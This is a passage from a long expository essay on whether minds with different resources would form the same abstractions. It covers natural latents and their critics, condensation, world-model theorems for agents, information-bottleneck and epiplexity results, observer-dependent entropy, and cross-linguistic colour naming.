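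Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from either part alone, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Suppose two switches are each on half the time and match on 90% of days. The only quantities that can be worked out with certainty from either switch alone are constants, and knowing a constant doesn't make the switches independent. Using the position of one switch as the latent gives a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits, and using no latent gives a mediation error of about 0.53 bits. Much of the world is probably like this, with parts that are related but don't contain copies of the same fact. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob will share concepts for those relations.

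Even where a natural latent exists, "is a function of" includes functions that nobody could compute in practice. People who hope an AI will share human concepts mean that somebody could recognise and translate them with reasonable effort. Erik and colleagues raised this encrypted-summary problem in 2023 about earlier versions of Wentworth's theory, using the example of a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to do and extremely hard to undo. Wentworth agreed entirely and said the problem had been his main project for the past month. The 2025 theorems still measure translation only by entropy.

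They also object that the answer depends on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

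Wentworth answered that influences in our universe are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into patches. How a mind describes the contents of a single patch makes no difference to the theory. One of the critics was unconvinced, because the centre of mass of many scattered particles seems a reasonable description to use. A mind's sensors could also affect which variables it starts with. A radio interferometer, for example, measures wave patterns spread across the sky, not the brightness at each point. A creature with senses like that would start with variables that each combine many points, although it could compute the local ones, as astronomers do.

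The critics also objected that many of the results held only in an infinite limit. The best known was the telephone theorem, about a long chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable cannot grow along the chain, so it eventually levels off, and in the limit whatever remains passes intact from link to link. But most useful abstractions apply at middle distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this point and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems largely meet the objection, since their error bounds hold for finite data.

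The theorems don't show that the shared concepts are roughly discrete, though. Erik and colleagues noted that Wentworth's mathematics defined all of the redundant information as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts. The same is true of a natural latent. If the pair of numbers "speed and temperature" is a natural latent for a gear, then so is the pair "speed plus temperature and speed minus temperature" (in some choice of units), because each pair can be calculated from the other. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice and Bob share the information in the pair, but not that either has a concept of temperature.

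No theorem showed that minds under ordinary pressures would come to use natural abstractions, or that the shared information would be small. Wentworth had once called the second claim "basically proven", but he conceded that he had been overexcited. His critics advised people to base their views on examples and experiments, and not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for most of the hypothesis.

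Wentworth and Lorell's later paper gives informal reasons why minds might settle on natural latents, one of which involves a computational limit. A natural latent contains the least information of all the latents that explain the dependence between two parts. A mind that has to send its knowledge of one part through a channel with limited capacity to predict the other would therefore tend to send the natural latent and drop the rest. This intuition supports Minsky's suspicion that scarcity makes minds alike, but it isn't a theorem.

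### Dividing the bundle into concepts

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation partly provides the discreteness that natural latents lack. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the manager wants the pile to be as small as possible.

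Suppose answers about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If the manager copied the equations into each subject's notebook, the clerk would have to carry them twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects. It's better to give differential equations their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. The notebooks stand for latent variables, and the ones with several tags are the abstractions.

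The pile can't contain less information than the answers do. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if it reaches that minimum for every set of questions. He proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond piece by piece, where each piece is a notebook together with all the more widely tagged notebooks that help to interpret it. A more general theorem covers nearly perfect arrangements, in which some of a concept's information may be stored in neighbouring notebooks.

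*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. Its main example is 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two groups. One model could predict each point from all the earlier points, another could use a neural network to generate the whole picture at once from random numbers, and a third could have separate variables for the groups and clusters. All three could fit the data, which is Quine's problem again, but only the third stays close to the minimum for most small sets of points.

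Condensation separates two concepts only if they bear on different questions. It would merge the gear's speed and temperature if every observation revealed both, but could separate them if some observations came from a thermometer and others from a strobe light. This seems about right, since a creature that never needed one without the other would have little reason to distinguish them.

A perfect condensation requires that any one observation be enough to work out all the shared latents behind it, and Demski notes that some data can't be condensed even approximately. He also says that the theory completely ignores how much computation is needed. It doesn't count the time the clerks spend following the notebooks' instructions, or the shelf space the notebooks take up. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. A manager who cared only about storage would compress everything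 into one unreadable block, and one who cared only about retrieval would write up each answer separately. Shared abstractions appear somewhere in between. If that is right, minds with plentiful memory might keep fewer general concepts and more ready-made answers, like the Rubik's cube solver with the giant lookup table.

### Competence requires a model of the world

The natural latent theorem assumes that agents already make the same predictions, so applying it requires a reason to expect that they would. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that intelligent agents need to represent the world. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can simply react to it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long-term goals must contain a model of the world.

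The agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions, and it can always see which state it is in. A world model is a table giving the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

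The proof reads the table off the agent's choices. It gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's actions show which one it has the better chance of achieving. Suppose an agent must commit itself in advance to an action having a certain result either at most 30 times in 100 tries or more than 30 times. By moving the threshold until the agent switches sides, an observer can estimate the probability of that result. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, then

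|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 101, the formula allows an error of up to 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5. Reducing that to 0.01 at the same success rate would take goals about 10,000 subgoals deep. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, but on goals of depth 201, has the same bound of 0.1. So even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can achieve very long goals at all.

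The first agent might treat a rare event as impossible, because its error could be 0.02 when the event's probability is only 0.01. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if its goals must all come true immediately after its first action. Even if such an agent behaves perfectly, no procedure can recover the probabilities from its behaviour.

They tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The procedure still recovered the table with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the theorem's rate of 1/√*n*. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole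 state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. For optimal agents, the model is exact. If fire and smoke always appear together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone brings in a machine that makes smoke without fire.

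These theorems make it more plausible that capable minds in the same environment will make similar predictions, whatever their design, but they don't show that the minds will have the same abstractions. In the 2025 theorem, the researchers supply the list of states, and the table gives the probabilities of moving between them without grouping them into anything like "apple" or "storm". The procedure also uses only the agent's behaviour. As with the two programs in the board game, this doesn't reveal whether the agent relies on general concepts or a memorised list. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

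Similar predictions lead to shared concepts only with something like a natural latent, and computational limits can keep two agents from making similar predictions in the first place. An agent that can manage only short sequences of subgoals may never have to learn about a rare event that matters a great deal to an agent with longer plans. The two would then disagree about the observations, and the natural latent theorem wouldn't apply to any concept that the long-term planner used to explain them.

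## Theory of observers with limited memory, time or hardware

The theorems on natural latents account for the information that two minds share, but not for the resources needed to store or compute it. Theories from data compression, cryptography and physics include these resources. They let us ask whether, when a mind's resources change, its categories stay the same, split into finer ones, or are replaced by categories that cut across them.

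### Summaries under a memory limit

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with summaries under a memory limit. Suppose a mind observes *X* and keeps only a summary *T*. The summary's rate is the mutual information I(*X*;*T*), the number of bits about *X* that it keeps. Its distortion is the average error, on some chosen measure, from using *T* in place of *X*. The rate-distortion function R(*D*) is the lowest rate at which the distortion is no more than *D*. If *T* sorts observations into *k* groups, its rate is at most log₂ *k* bits, as *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes. That limit is 1 bit for two groups and about 1.58 bits for three.

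The difficulty is choosing the measure of error. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argue that this choice amounts to choosing which features matter, and that nobody knows the right measure for something like speech. They replace it with a second variable, *Y*, that the summary should help to predict. The best summary minimises

I(*X*;*T*) − βI(*T*;*Y*)

The first term is the memory the summary uses, and the second is how much information it contains about *Y*. The number β sets how many bits of memory one bit of prediction is worth. For a recording of speech, *Y* could be the words or the identity of the speaker, and each choice leads to a different summary of the same sound.

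For the eight animals from the first section, let *Y* be whether the animal is a mammal or a bird. Sorting them into mammals and birds uses 1 bit and gives 1 bit of information about *Y*, so it scores 1 − β. Keeping no summary scores 0, and remembering the exact animal scores 3 − β. When β is above 1, the best summary is mammals and birds, and splitting either group doesn't improve the score, however large β is. When β is below 1, the best summary is empty. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) shows that this is true for any *X* and *Y*.

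If *Y* is flight, the best summary sorts animals by whether they fly, so a single category can include both mammals and birds. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) proves a more general result for an observation made of two independent parts. The most economical summary for predicting one part contains nothing about the other, so a mind can't extend a summary made for one into an equally economical summary for the other. As in the pixel game, the categories cut across each other because the goals differ. Extra memory in that game only split the categories.

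But extra memory can also produce categories that cut across the old ones. In a made-up example, a mind sorts six equally likely numbers into groups and remembers each number as the average of its group. Its error is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers and those averages.

| Numbers | Best two groups | Error | Best three groups | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 1.5 |
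| 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 | {0, 1, 10, 11}, {100, 101} | 101.5 | {0, 1}, {10, 11}, {100, 101} | 1.5 |

With the evenly spaced numbers, a mind with room for three groups puts 3 and 4 together, while a mind with room for two separates them, so neither grouping is a finer version of the other. Someone who knows only which of the three groups a number is in needs, on average, another third of a bit to tell which of the two groups it is in. Going from two groups to three takes 0.92 bits on average. With the unevenly spaced numbers, the larger mind splits one of the smaller mind's groups. The gaps between 1 and 10 and between 11 and 100 are so wide that a good grouping crosses one only when there is too little room to respect both.

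If a mind sorts things into a few sharp groups, whether its categories stay the same when its memory capacity changes depends on whether there are gaps between those things. There are wide gaps between chemical elements, and probably between most species of large animal, while people's heights vary continuously. The best two groups for height divide at the average, but the best three include a medium group that straddles it. Colour is also continuous, and languages divide it with a small number of words.

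Engineers study a version of this problem called successive refinement. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) describes a sender who gives a rough message to one receiver and the same message plus some extra detail to another. Reusing the rough message generally increases the error of the detailed description. If the mind with evenly spaced numbers must keep {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and split one of them, its error is 2.5 instead of 1.5. William Equitz and Thomas Cover worked out in 1991 when reuse adds no error, and *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) derives the same condition in a different way. Roughly, the condition is that a best rough description can be produced from a best detailed description without looking at the original again.

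Refinement can work without gaps when a code describes very long runs of observations together. *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression* (2021) shows that, in this asymptotic setting, refinement always works under squared error for a quantity with a bell-curve distribution, which has no gaps. A mind that has to classify each person as they walk in can't use such a code, and its division of heights into three groups still cuts across its division into two.

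*Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) proves that refinement also requires no extra bits for independent observations with a finite number of possible values, if error is measured as the uncertainty that the summary leaves about them. This doesn't help the natural abstraction hypothesis much, because any two summaries that keep the same number of bits are equally good on that measure. Sorting the eight animals into mammals and birds leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, and so does Bob's strange grouping of vampire bat, cow, parrot and penguin. A mind can therefore keep its old categories as its memory grows, but two minds have no reason to start with the same ones.

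The rate counts only the bits in the finished summary, but memory also limits what a mind can learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of parity. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches and a light that comes on when an odd number of switches in some unknown subset are up. Writing down which switches matter takes 1,000 bits. A learner who can store a little over 1,000 random examples, or about a million bits, can find the answer by algebra. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that if the learner's memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches, the number of examples needed grows exponentially. Two minds could therefore both have enough memory to store this concept when only one has enough to discover it.

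### A concept that only a fast mind can find

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) points out that Shannon's measures describe an ideal observer with unlimited memory and computing power. Another made-up example shows what these measures leave out when an observer has limited time. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast procedure can tell apart from coin flips. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but haven't proved it. Suppose one of them turns a random 256-bit seed into a 2,000-bit string. Let *X*₁ be the first half of the string and *X*₂ the second.

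A mind with unlimited time can try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds to find the one that produces *X*₁. Almost certainly only one seed fits, because there are far more possible halves than seeds. The mind can find the same seed from *X*₂, so the seed is redundant across the two halves. The seed also mediates between them, because anyone who knows it can work out both halves exactly. It is therefore a natural latent, and the two halves share 256 bits of information.

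A mind with limited time sees the two halves of the 2,000-bit string as unrelated noise, so its best model treats them as independent and needs no latent variable. It thinks that all 2²⁰⁰⁰ strings are equally likely, while a mind with unlimited time thinks that at most 2²⁵⁶ are possible. The natural latent theorem doesn't apply to these two minds because they assign different probabilities to the observations.

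The limited mind can't find the seed itself, but if someone told it the seed, it could understand and use the concept, and check it by running the generator once and confirming that both halves match. With a 40-bit seed, computers could find the concept and people couldn't, provided that no method is faster than trying the roughly 1.1 trillion seeds one by one. A computer that tests a billion seeds a second would finish in about 18 minutes, while a person who tests one a minute would take about two million years. Encrypted messages hide structure in this way, but nobody knows how common such hidden structure is in nature.

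### Measuring the structure that an observer can find

Finzi and colleagues define how much structure an observer can find in data *X* within a time limit *T*. (This *T* is a time, not a summary.) They consider every program *P* that can calculate the probability of any possible data, and produce random samples, within the limit. Each program gets a score in bits:

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The total for a program is its length plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. The program with the lowest total includes a regularity only if this saves more bits than the regularity takes to state. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data. The average number of bits then needed to record the data is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to the observer.

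A string of *n* coin flips has a time-bounded entropy of about *n* bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that when a pseudorandom generator stretches *k* bits into *n*, its output has a time-bounded entropy of more than *n* − 2 − *n*ε and an epiplexity of at most a constant plus *n*ε for observers limited to polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast procedure might have in telling the output from noise. In the seed example, the output has roughly 2,000 bits of apparent randomness and hardly any structure for these observers, although its ordinary entropy is only 256 bits.

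Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. They use a network's training curve to estimate how much information the network absorbs. The simpler of their two methods takes the network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts, and adds up how far the loss is above its final value at each step of training. The total is small if the data are noise, because the loss never falls, and also if the data are very simple, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large only when the network keeps improving for a long time. Their more rigorous method, in which one network learns from samples produced by another, usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order by how much structure they have.

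They tried this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The results for three rules were very different:

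- Rule 15 produced little randomness and little structure. Under this rule each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the pattern has simply moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly.
- Rule 30 produced as much apparent randomness as possible and no measurable structure. The networks made no progress.
- Rule 54 produced a moderate amount of randomness and a lot of structure. The networks kept improving slowly as their computing budget grew.

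Each of the three rules takes eight bits to state, and an observer with enough time could predict all of them perfectly, so the differences exist only for observers who can't run all the steps.

The order of the data can also affect what a limited observer learns, so two minds with the same computing power and the same facts could form different abstractions. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information, and an unlimited observer would learn the same thing from either. But with enough computing power, the networks given the position first learned more structure. After some further training on new tasks, they did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Working backwards from the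 position to the moves apparently forced them to represent the board in more detail.

Epiplexity is limited evidence about shared concepts because it measures the length of the best program, not its contents. Two observers could find the same amount of structure and have quite different concepts. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) also calls it a static quantity that doesn't depend on how learning takes place. This matters because a real mind may never find the best program it has time to run.

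### Why slow observers need gliders

There are some concepts that a slow observer can't find, and others that it needs but a fast observer can do without. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton that John Conway invented, has examples of the second kind. Its cells lie on a grid, and each is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce blocks that stay still, patterns that blink, and gliders, groups of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. Some patterns, called guns, send out gliders endlessly.

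An observer with unlimited time can predict any Game of Life board with a very short program that runs the rules. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, 2,000 steps take two billion cell updates. An observer who recognises a lone glider can tell at once that it will end up 500 cells further along the diagonal. To predict a crowded board this way, the observer must also know the other kinds of pattern and what happens when they collide. That knowledge makes the program longer but the calculation faster, so a slow observer needs more concepts than a fast one.

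Finzi and colleagues use this idea to define emergence. They call a system emergent if a faster and a slower observer find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but the slower observer finds more over many steps, and the difference grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

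One experiment tested the idea on rule 54, which also produces moving patterns that collide. The networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some predicted it directly, and others wrote out the row every four steps. At lower compute budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Networks that wrote out only one, three or seven intermediate rows never did better than the direct ones.

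Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks were learning more and more kinds of moving pattern, while the step-by-step networks had learned to run the rule. This is plausible, but they inferred it from description lengths and didn't identify the patterns inside the networks. The sharp drop in description length is still good evidence that more computing power can make a mind's best model of the world simpler.

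The unlimited observer could recognise gliders but doesn't need to, just as Nozick's Martians could recognise a stock market order but don't need the concept. Slow observers with more computing power would probably have longer lists of patterns. The glider should be on most of the lists, because it is small and common and keeps its shape as it moves.

For the natural world, running the rules probably becomes the better method only with more computation than any observer could have. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a simulation from the basic laws of physics might be a much simpler model of natural data, but that no physically possible observer could run it. If so, humans, aliens and AI systems are all below the threshold and need something like gliders.

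Within that range, an observer with more computing power should generally find more structure, but the gains are slow. Finzi and colleagues combined their simpler method with published formulas for how the loss of language models falls as the models and their training data grow. While computing power is scarce, epiplexity, their measure of structure, grows as computing power to the power 0.19, so an observer with ten times the computing power finds about 55% more structure. For a fixed dataset, epiplexity eventually levels off. These estimates depend on the published formulas and don't show whether the extra structure subdivides the old categories or cuts across them.

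### Temperature and entropy for an observer who tracks molecules

Temperature was the best example of a natural latent in the previous section, but an observer who could follow every molecule might not have the concept. A molecule of air collides about seven billion times a second, and each collision multiplies a small error in the observer's estimate of its direction by roughly 200. An error of one part in 10³⁰ therefore becomes as large as it can be after about 13 collisions, or two billionths of a second. To follow the gas for one second, an observer would need about 50 billion extra bits of precision for each molecule, and quantum mechanics rules out anything close to that.

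An observer that could do it anyway could still calculate temperature and use it to tell which of two objects will warm the other. But the observer wouldn't need temperature to predict what the gas will do.

Thermodynamic entropy is in more trouble. It is essentially the logarithm of the number of molecular arrangements that fit what the observer knows about the gas. For ordinary observers this number is enormous, but someone who knows the position and velocity of every molecule is left with a single arrangement, so the entropy is zero. This difference has practical consequences. In James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment, a demon who can see molecules opens a small door only for the fast ones, and so makes one side of a box hotter without doing any work. (Later physicists argued that the demon must pay for this when it erases its memory.)

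The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that entropy always depends on which variables an observer can measure and control. In a 1992 paper, he applied this idea to the Gibbs paradox, which concerns a box divided by a partition, with one mole of gas on each side. Removing the partition raises the entropy by about 11.5 joules per kelvin if the gases are different, but doesn't change it if they are identical. The puzzle is that the increase doesn't shrink as the gases become more similar.

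Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon that no chemist can yet distinguish. Chemists who mix them will say the entropy hasn't changed, and none of their experiments will contradict them. Later, someone discovers a substance that dissolves only one kind, which lets chemists build a device that gets useful work from the mixing, up to about 3,500 joules at room temperature. These chemists will say the entropy goes up when the gases mix without such a device. Jaynes thinks both groups are right, because each has the correct entropy for the variables it can control.

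The thermodynamicist Kenneth Denbigh objected in 1981 to the idea that entropy is subjective. He argued that anyone who specifies the same variables will get the same value, so entropy is no more a matter of opinion than other physical quantities. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Jaynes says. In the argon example, the later chemists have only split one of the earlier chemists' categories, and they could easily explain the old entropy values. The two groups disagree because of their instruments, not because of how much they can compute. Jaynes's account also does little to predict which variables a new kind of mind would choose.

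If all the gas in a box starts in the left half and then spreads out, its final positions and velocities still contain the information that it began on the left, because the laws of motion preserve information. Reversing every velocity exactly would send the gas back. An observer with unlimited computing power and perfect measurements could work out from the final state where the gas began. We can't, so the spread-out gas looks random to us.

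In 2023, the physicist Stephen Wolfram based an explanation of the second law of thermodynamics on this idea. The motion of the molecules is computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find the outcome much faster than by following every step. Observers like us are computationally bounded, so we can't follow the steps. In effect, the collisions encrypt the simple starting state, and entropy increases because we can't decrypt it. An observer who could decrypt it would have no reason to believe in the second law. On this account, the spread-out gas resembles the output of the pseudorandom generator, with the starting state as its seed.

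A simple case suggests that entropy can rise without computational irreducibility. Imagine a gas whose molecules pass straight through one another. They begin in the left half of a box and bounce only off the walls, so a short formula gives each molecule's position at any later time. The gas still spreads through the whole box because its molecules have different velocities, and an observer who can't store every position and velocity will see the entropy rise. A memory limit is therefore enough to produce this part of the second law. But a hot gas and a cold gas of this kind would mix without reaching a common temperature, because their molecules would have to collide to exchange energy.

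Nobody has proved that real gases are computationally irreducible. Wolfram also claims that observers who are computationally bounded and see themselves as persisting through time must arrive at general relativity and quantum mechanics. If so, aliens with both features would share the core of our physics, while very different observers might not. Unlike the more modest point about gases, this claim depends on his own theory of fundamental physics, which has little support among physicists.

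Temperature therefore seems to be an abstraction that any observer who could actually exist would share. Entropy is shared in a weaker sense, because observers with different instruments may assign different values to the same gas but can translate between them if they state which variables they are using.

### Classical and quantum memory

Physics has a precise example of how simplicity may depend on hardware. In *The Ambiguity of Simplicity*, Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2016) call one process simpler than another if predicting it as well as possible takes less memory. They found that an observer with ordinary memory and an observer with quantum memory can disagree about which of two processes is simpler.

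Their measure uses causal states. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they lead to exactly the same predictions about its future. Causal states are therefore an abstraction of the past that keeps everything useful for prediction and nothing else. In terms of the information bottleneck, *X* is the past, *Y* is the future, and β is so large that accurate prediction matters far more than saving memory. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explores the connection between the two approaches. The classical memory a process requires is the entropy of its causal states.

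The main example is the Ising chain, a standard model of magnetism in which tiny magnets in a long row each point up or down. Neighbours tend to line up with each other and with an outside magnetic field, and heat disturbs this alignment. To predict the next magnet, someone reading the row from left to right needs to remember only the last one they read, because the earlier ones don't improve the prediction. The chain therefore has two causal states, "the last one was up" and "the last one was down".

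A quantum memory can store these two states in less space than a classical one because quantum states can overlap. If "up" and "down" lead to similar predictions, the quantum memory can represent them with nearly identical states, which takes less than one bit. A classical memory has to keep them fully separate even if the predictions differ only slightly.

The paper's formulas give these values, in bits, for a cooler and a hotter chain, with temperatures in the model's own units.

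| Temperature | Classical memory | Quantum memory | Information the past gives about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.63 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The cooler chain is simpler for the classical observer because its magnets mostly point along the field, so recording the last one takes less memory. In the hotter chain, up and down are almost equally common, and remembering which came last takes nearly a full bit. But the quantum observer finds the hotter chain simpler, because the last magnet affects the next one so little that the two quantum states are nearly identical. Aghamohammadi and colleagues compared chains at temperatures from 0 to 5 and found that the classical and quantum rankings differ for most pairs.

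No better quantum method could restore the classical order for this pair of chains, because neither classical nor quantum memory can be smaller than the information that the past gives about the future. That information is 0.16 bits for the cooler chain, and quantum memory already handles the hotter chain with 0.08 bits. Aghamohammadi and colleagues also prove that if quantum memory offers a saving for at least one process, the two observers must rank some pairs of processes differently.

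Classical and quantum observers can disagree about how much memory a model needs, which is a problem for arguments that depend on simplicity, such as Minsky's. But it doesn't follow that minds with different hardware would form different abstractions. In this method, each quantum state corresponds to one causal state, so both observers distinguish "last one up" from "last one down" and make identical predictions.

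Part of the disagreement also comes from requiring perfect prediction. In the hotter chain, a classical observer uses 0.99 bits of memory to gain 0.03 bits of information about the future. A classical observer short of memory would probably accept slightly worse predictions and stop tracking the last magnet. It would then treat the hotter chain as a series of independent coin flips, which is very close to how the quantum observer already stores it.

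## Colour and number in human languages and other animals

If memory limits shape categories as rate-distortion theory predicts, the effect should show up in colour words, because languages differ widely in how many they have. English has eleven common ones, and some languages have about three. All the speakers have much the same eyes and brains, so the limit on a community's vocabulary varies rather than the capacity of individual minds. Number allows a comparison between less similar minds. Crows and monkeys can both judge how many dots are on a screen, although their brains evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years.

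### Colour words as a compressed code

In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used these data and similar data for English to test whether languages compress colours into words about as well as possible.

In their model, a speaker sees a chip and forms a slightly blurred impression of it, represented as a bell curve over similar colours. The speaker says one word, and the listener guesses the colour. A vocabulary's complexity is the number of bits its words carry about the speaker's impressions, and its accuracy is the number of bits they carry about the colour itself. By the information bottleneck formula, the best vocabulary minimises complexity minus β times accuracy. A vocabulary that used the same word for all colours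 would have zero complexity and tell the listener nothing. A vocabulary with a separate word for each chip would have a complexity of about 8.4 bits, assuming that every chip came up equally often.

The model uses a measure of how similar any two colours look to people. Zaslavsky and colleagues took it from CIELAB, a standard colour space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. The model also uses how often people talk about each colour. Nobody has measured this for 110 cultures, so the researchers estimated it from the naming data and tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate.

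On average, the languages came within 0.18 bits of the theoretical limit. To test whether almost any vocabulary would do as well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the circle of hues. For 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary did better than all 39 variants, and for the rest it did better than most of them. The best-fitting β was about 1.03, just above the point at which a single word for all colours would be best.

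The resemblance between real and ideal categories depends heavily on the estimate of how often people talk about each colour, which itself came from colour names. Assuming instead that people mention all colours equally often raises the average dissimilarity between them from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1. The languages' efficiency is a fairly robust result, because the same assumption raises their average distance from the limit only to 0.24 bits. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) provide some separate support for taking usage into account. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, they argue that words like "red" are widespread because of how people use them, not because the colours are especially striking.

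### Are small vocabularies coarser?

When Zaslavsky and colleagues gradually raised β in the model, new categories appeared at certain critical values, mostly by splitting off from older ones. The order roughly matches a sequence that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969, in which languages first distinguish dark from light, then add red, then green and yellow, then blue. New categories are also weak at first. Agarabi and Dyimini each have six main colour categories, but the blue category is well established in Dyimini, while Agarabi speakers disagree about which word to use for blue colour chips. The model puts Agarabi at a slightly lower β, close to where blue first appears.

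Languages with few colour words seem to have mostly coarser versions of the categories found in languages with many. For example, *The evolution of GRUE* notes that many African languages have one word for the whole green-blue region, which English divides in two.

There are exceptions. The psychologist Debi Roberson and her colleagues reported in 2000 that the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have a boundary between two of their colour words in the middle of what English speakers call green, although speakers of either language could learn the other's boundaries by looking at a few chips. The model's categories also shift a little between splits. This is what we'd expect from the earlier example of evenly spaced numbers, because colour has no gaps to fix the boundaries.

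The model also wrongly predicts that a yellow category appears first, followed by black, white and red. The languages with the smallest vocabularies have black, white and red without a dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be efficient without being optimal. One abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports extensive evidence that languages lose colour terms as well as gain them.

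A language with few colour words can also leave some colours unnamed instead of covering them with broad categories. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania named, on average, only about 12 of 23 coloured tiles. "Don't know" was the most common answer. In 74% of cases, the tiles that a speaker gave the same name all fell within one of the colour categories found in languages worldwide. This figure probably overstates the fit with those categories, since a word that a speaker uses for only one tile can't cross a boundary. No speaker had words for all of the categories, and the ones they had varied from speaker to speaker.

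Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, argues that the Hadza results could come from the tiles, because some were more saturated (more vivid) than others. *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages* makes the same criticism of the chips in the World Color Survey. If speakers everywhere pick out the most vivid chips, their categories will look alike partly because of which chips the researchers chose.

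### Efficient vocabularies that nobody uses

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found a more serious problem with the efficiency account. They generated 800 artificial vocabularies of three to ten words each by picking random chips as category centres and assigning nearby colours to them. They kept only vocabularies whose complexity fell within the range of the survey's languages, from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, which is about as much information as two to six equally common words with sharp boundaries would carry.

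All the artificial vocabularies were highly efficient, and most were close to some human language. But 38% were quite unlike any language in the survey, and these tended to be more efficient than the real languages. The 39 variants in the earlier test only shifted a vocabulary around the hue circle, which is just one way of changing it, so that test made human languages look more special than they are.

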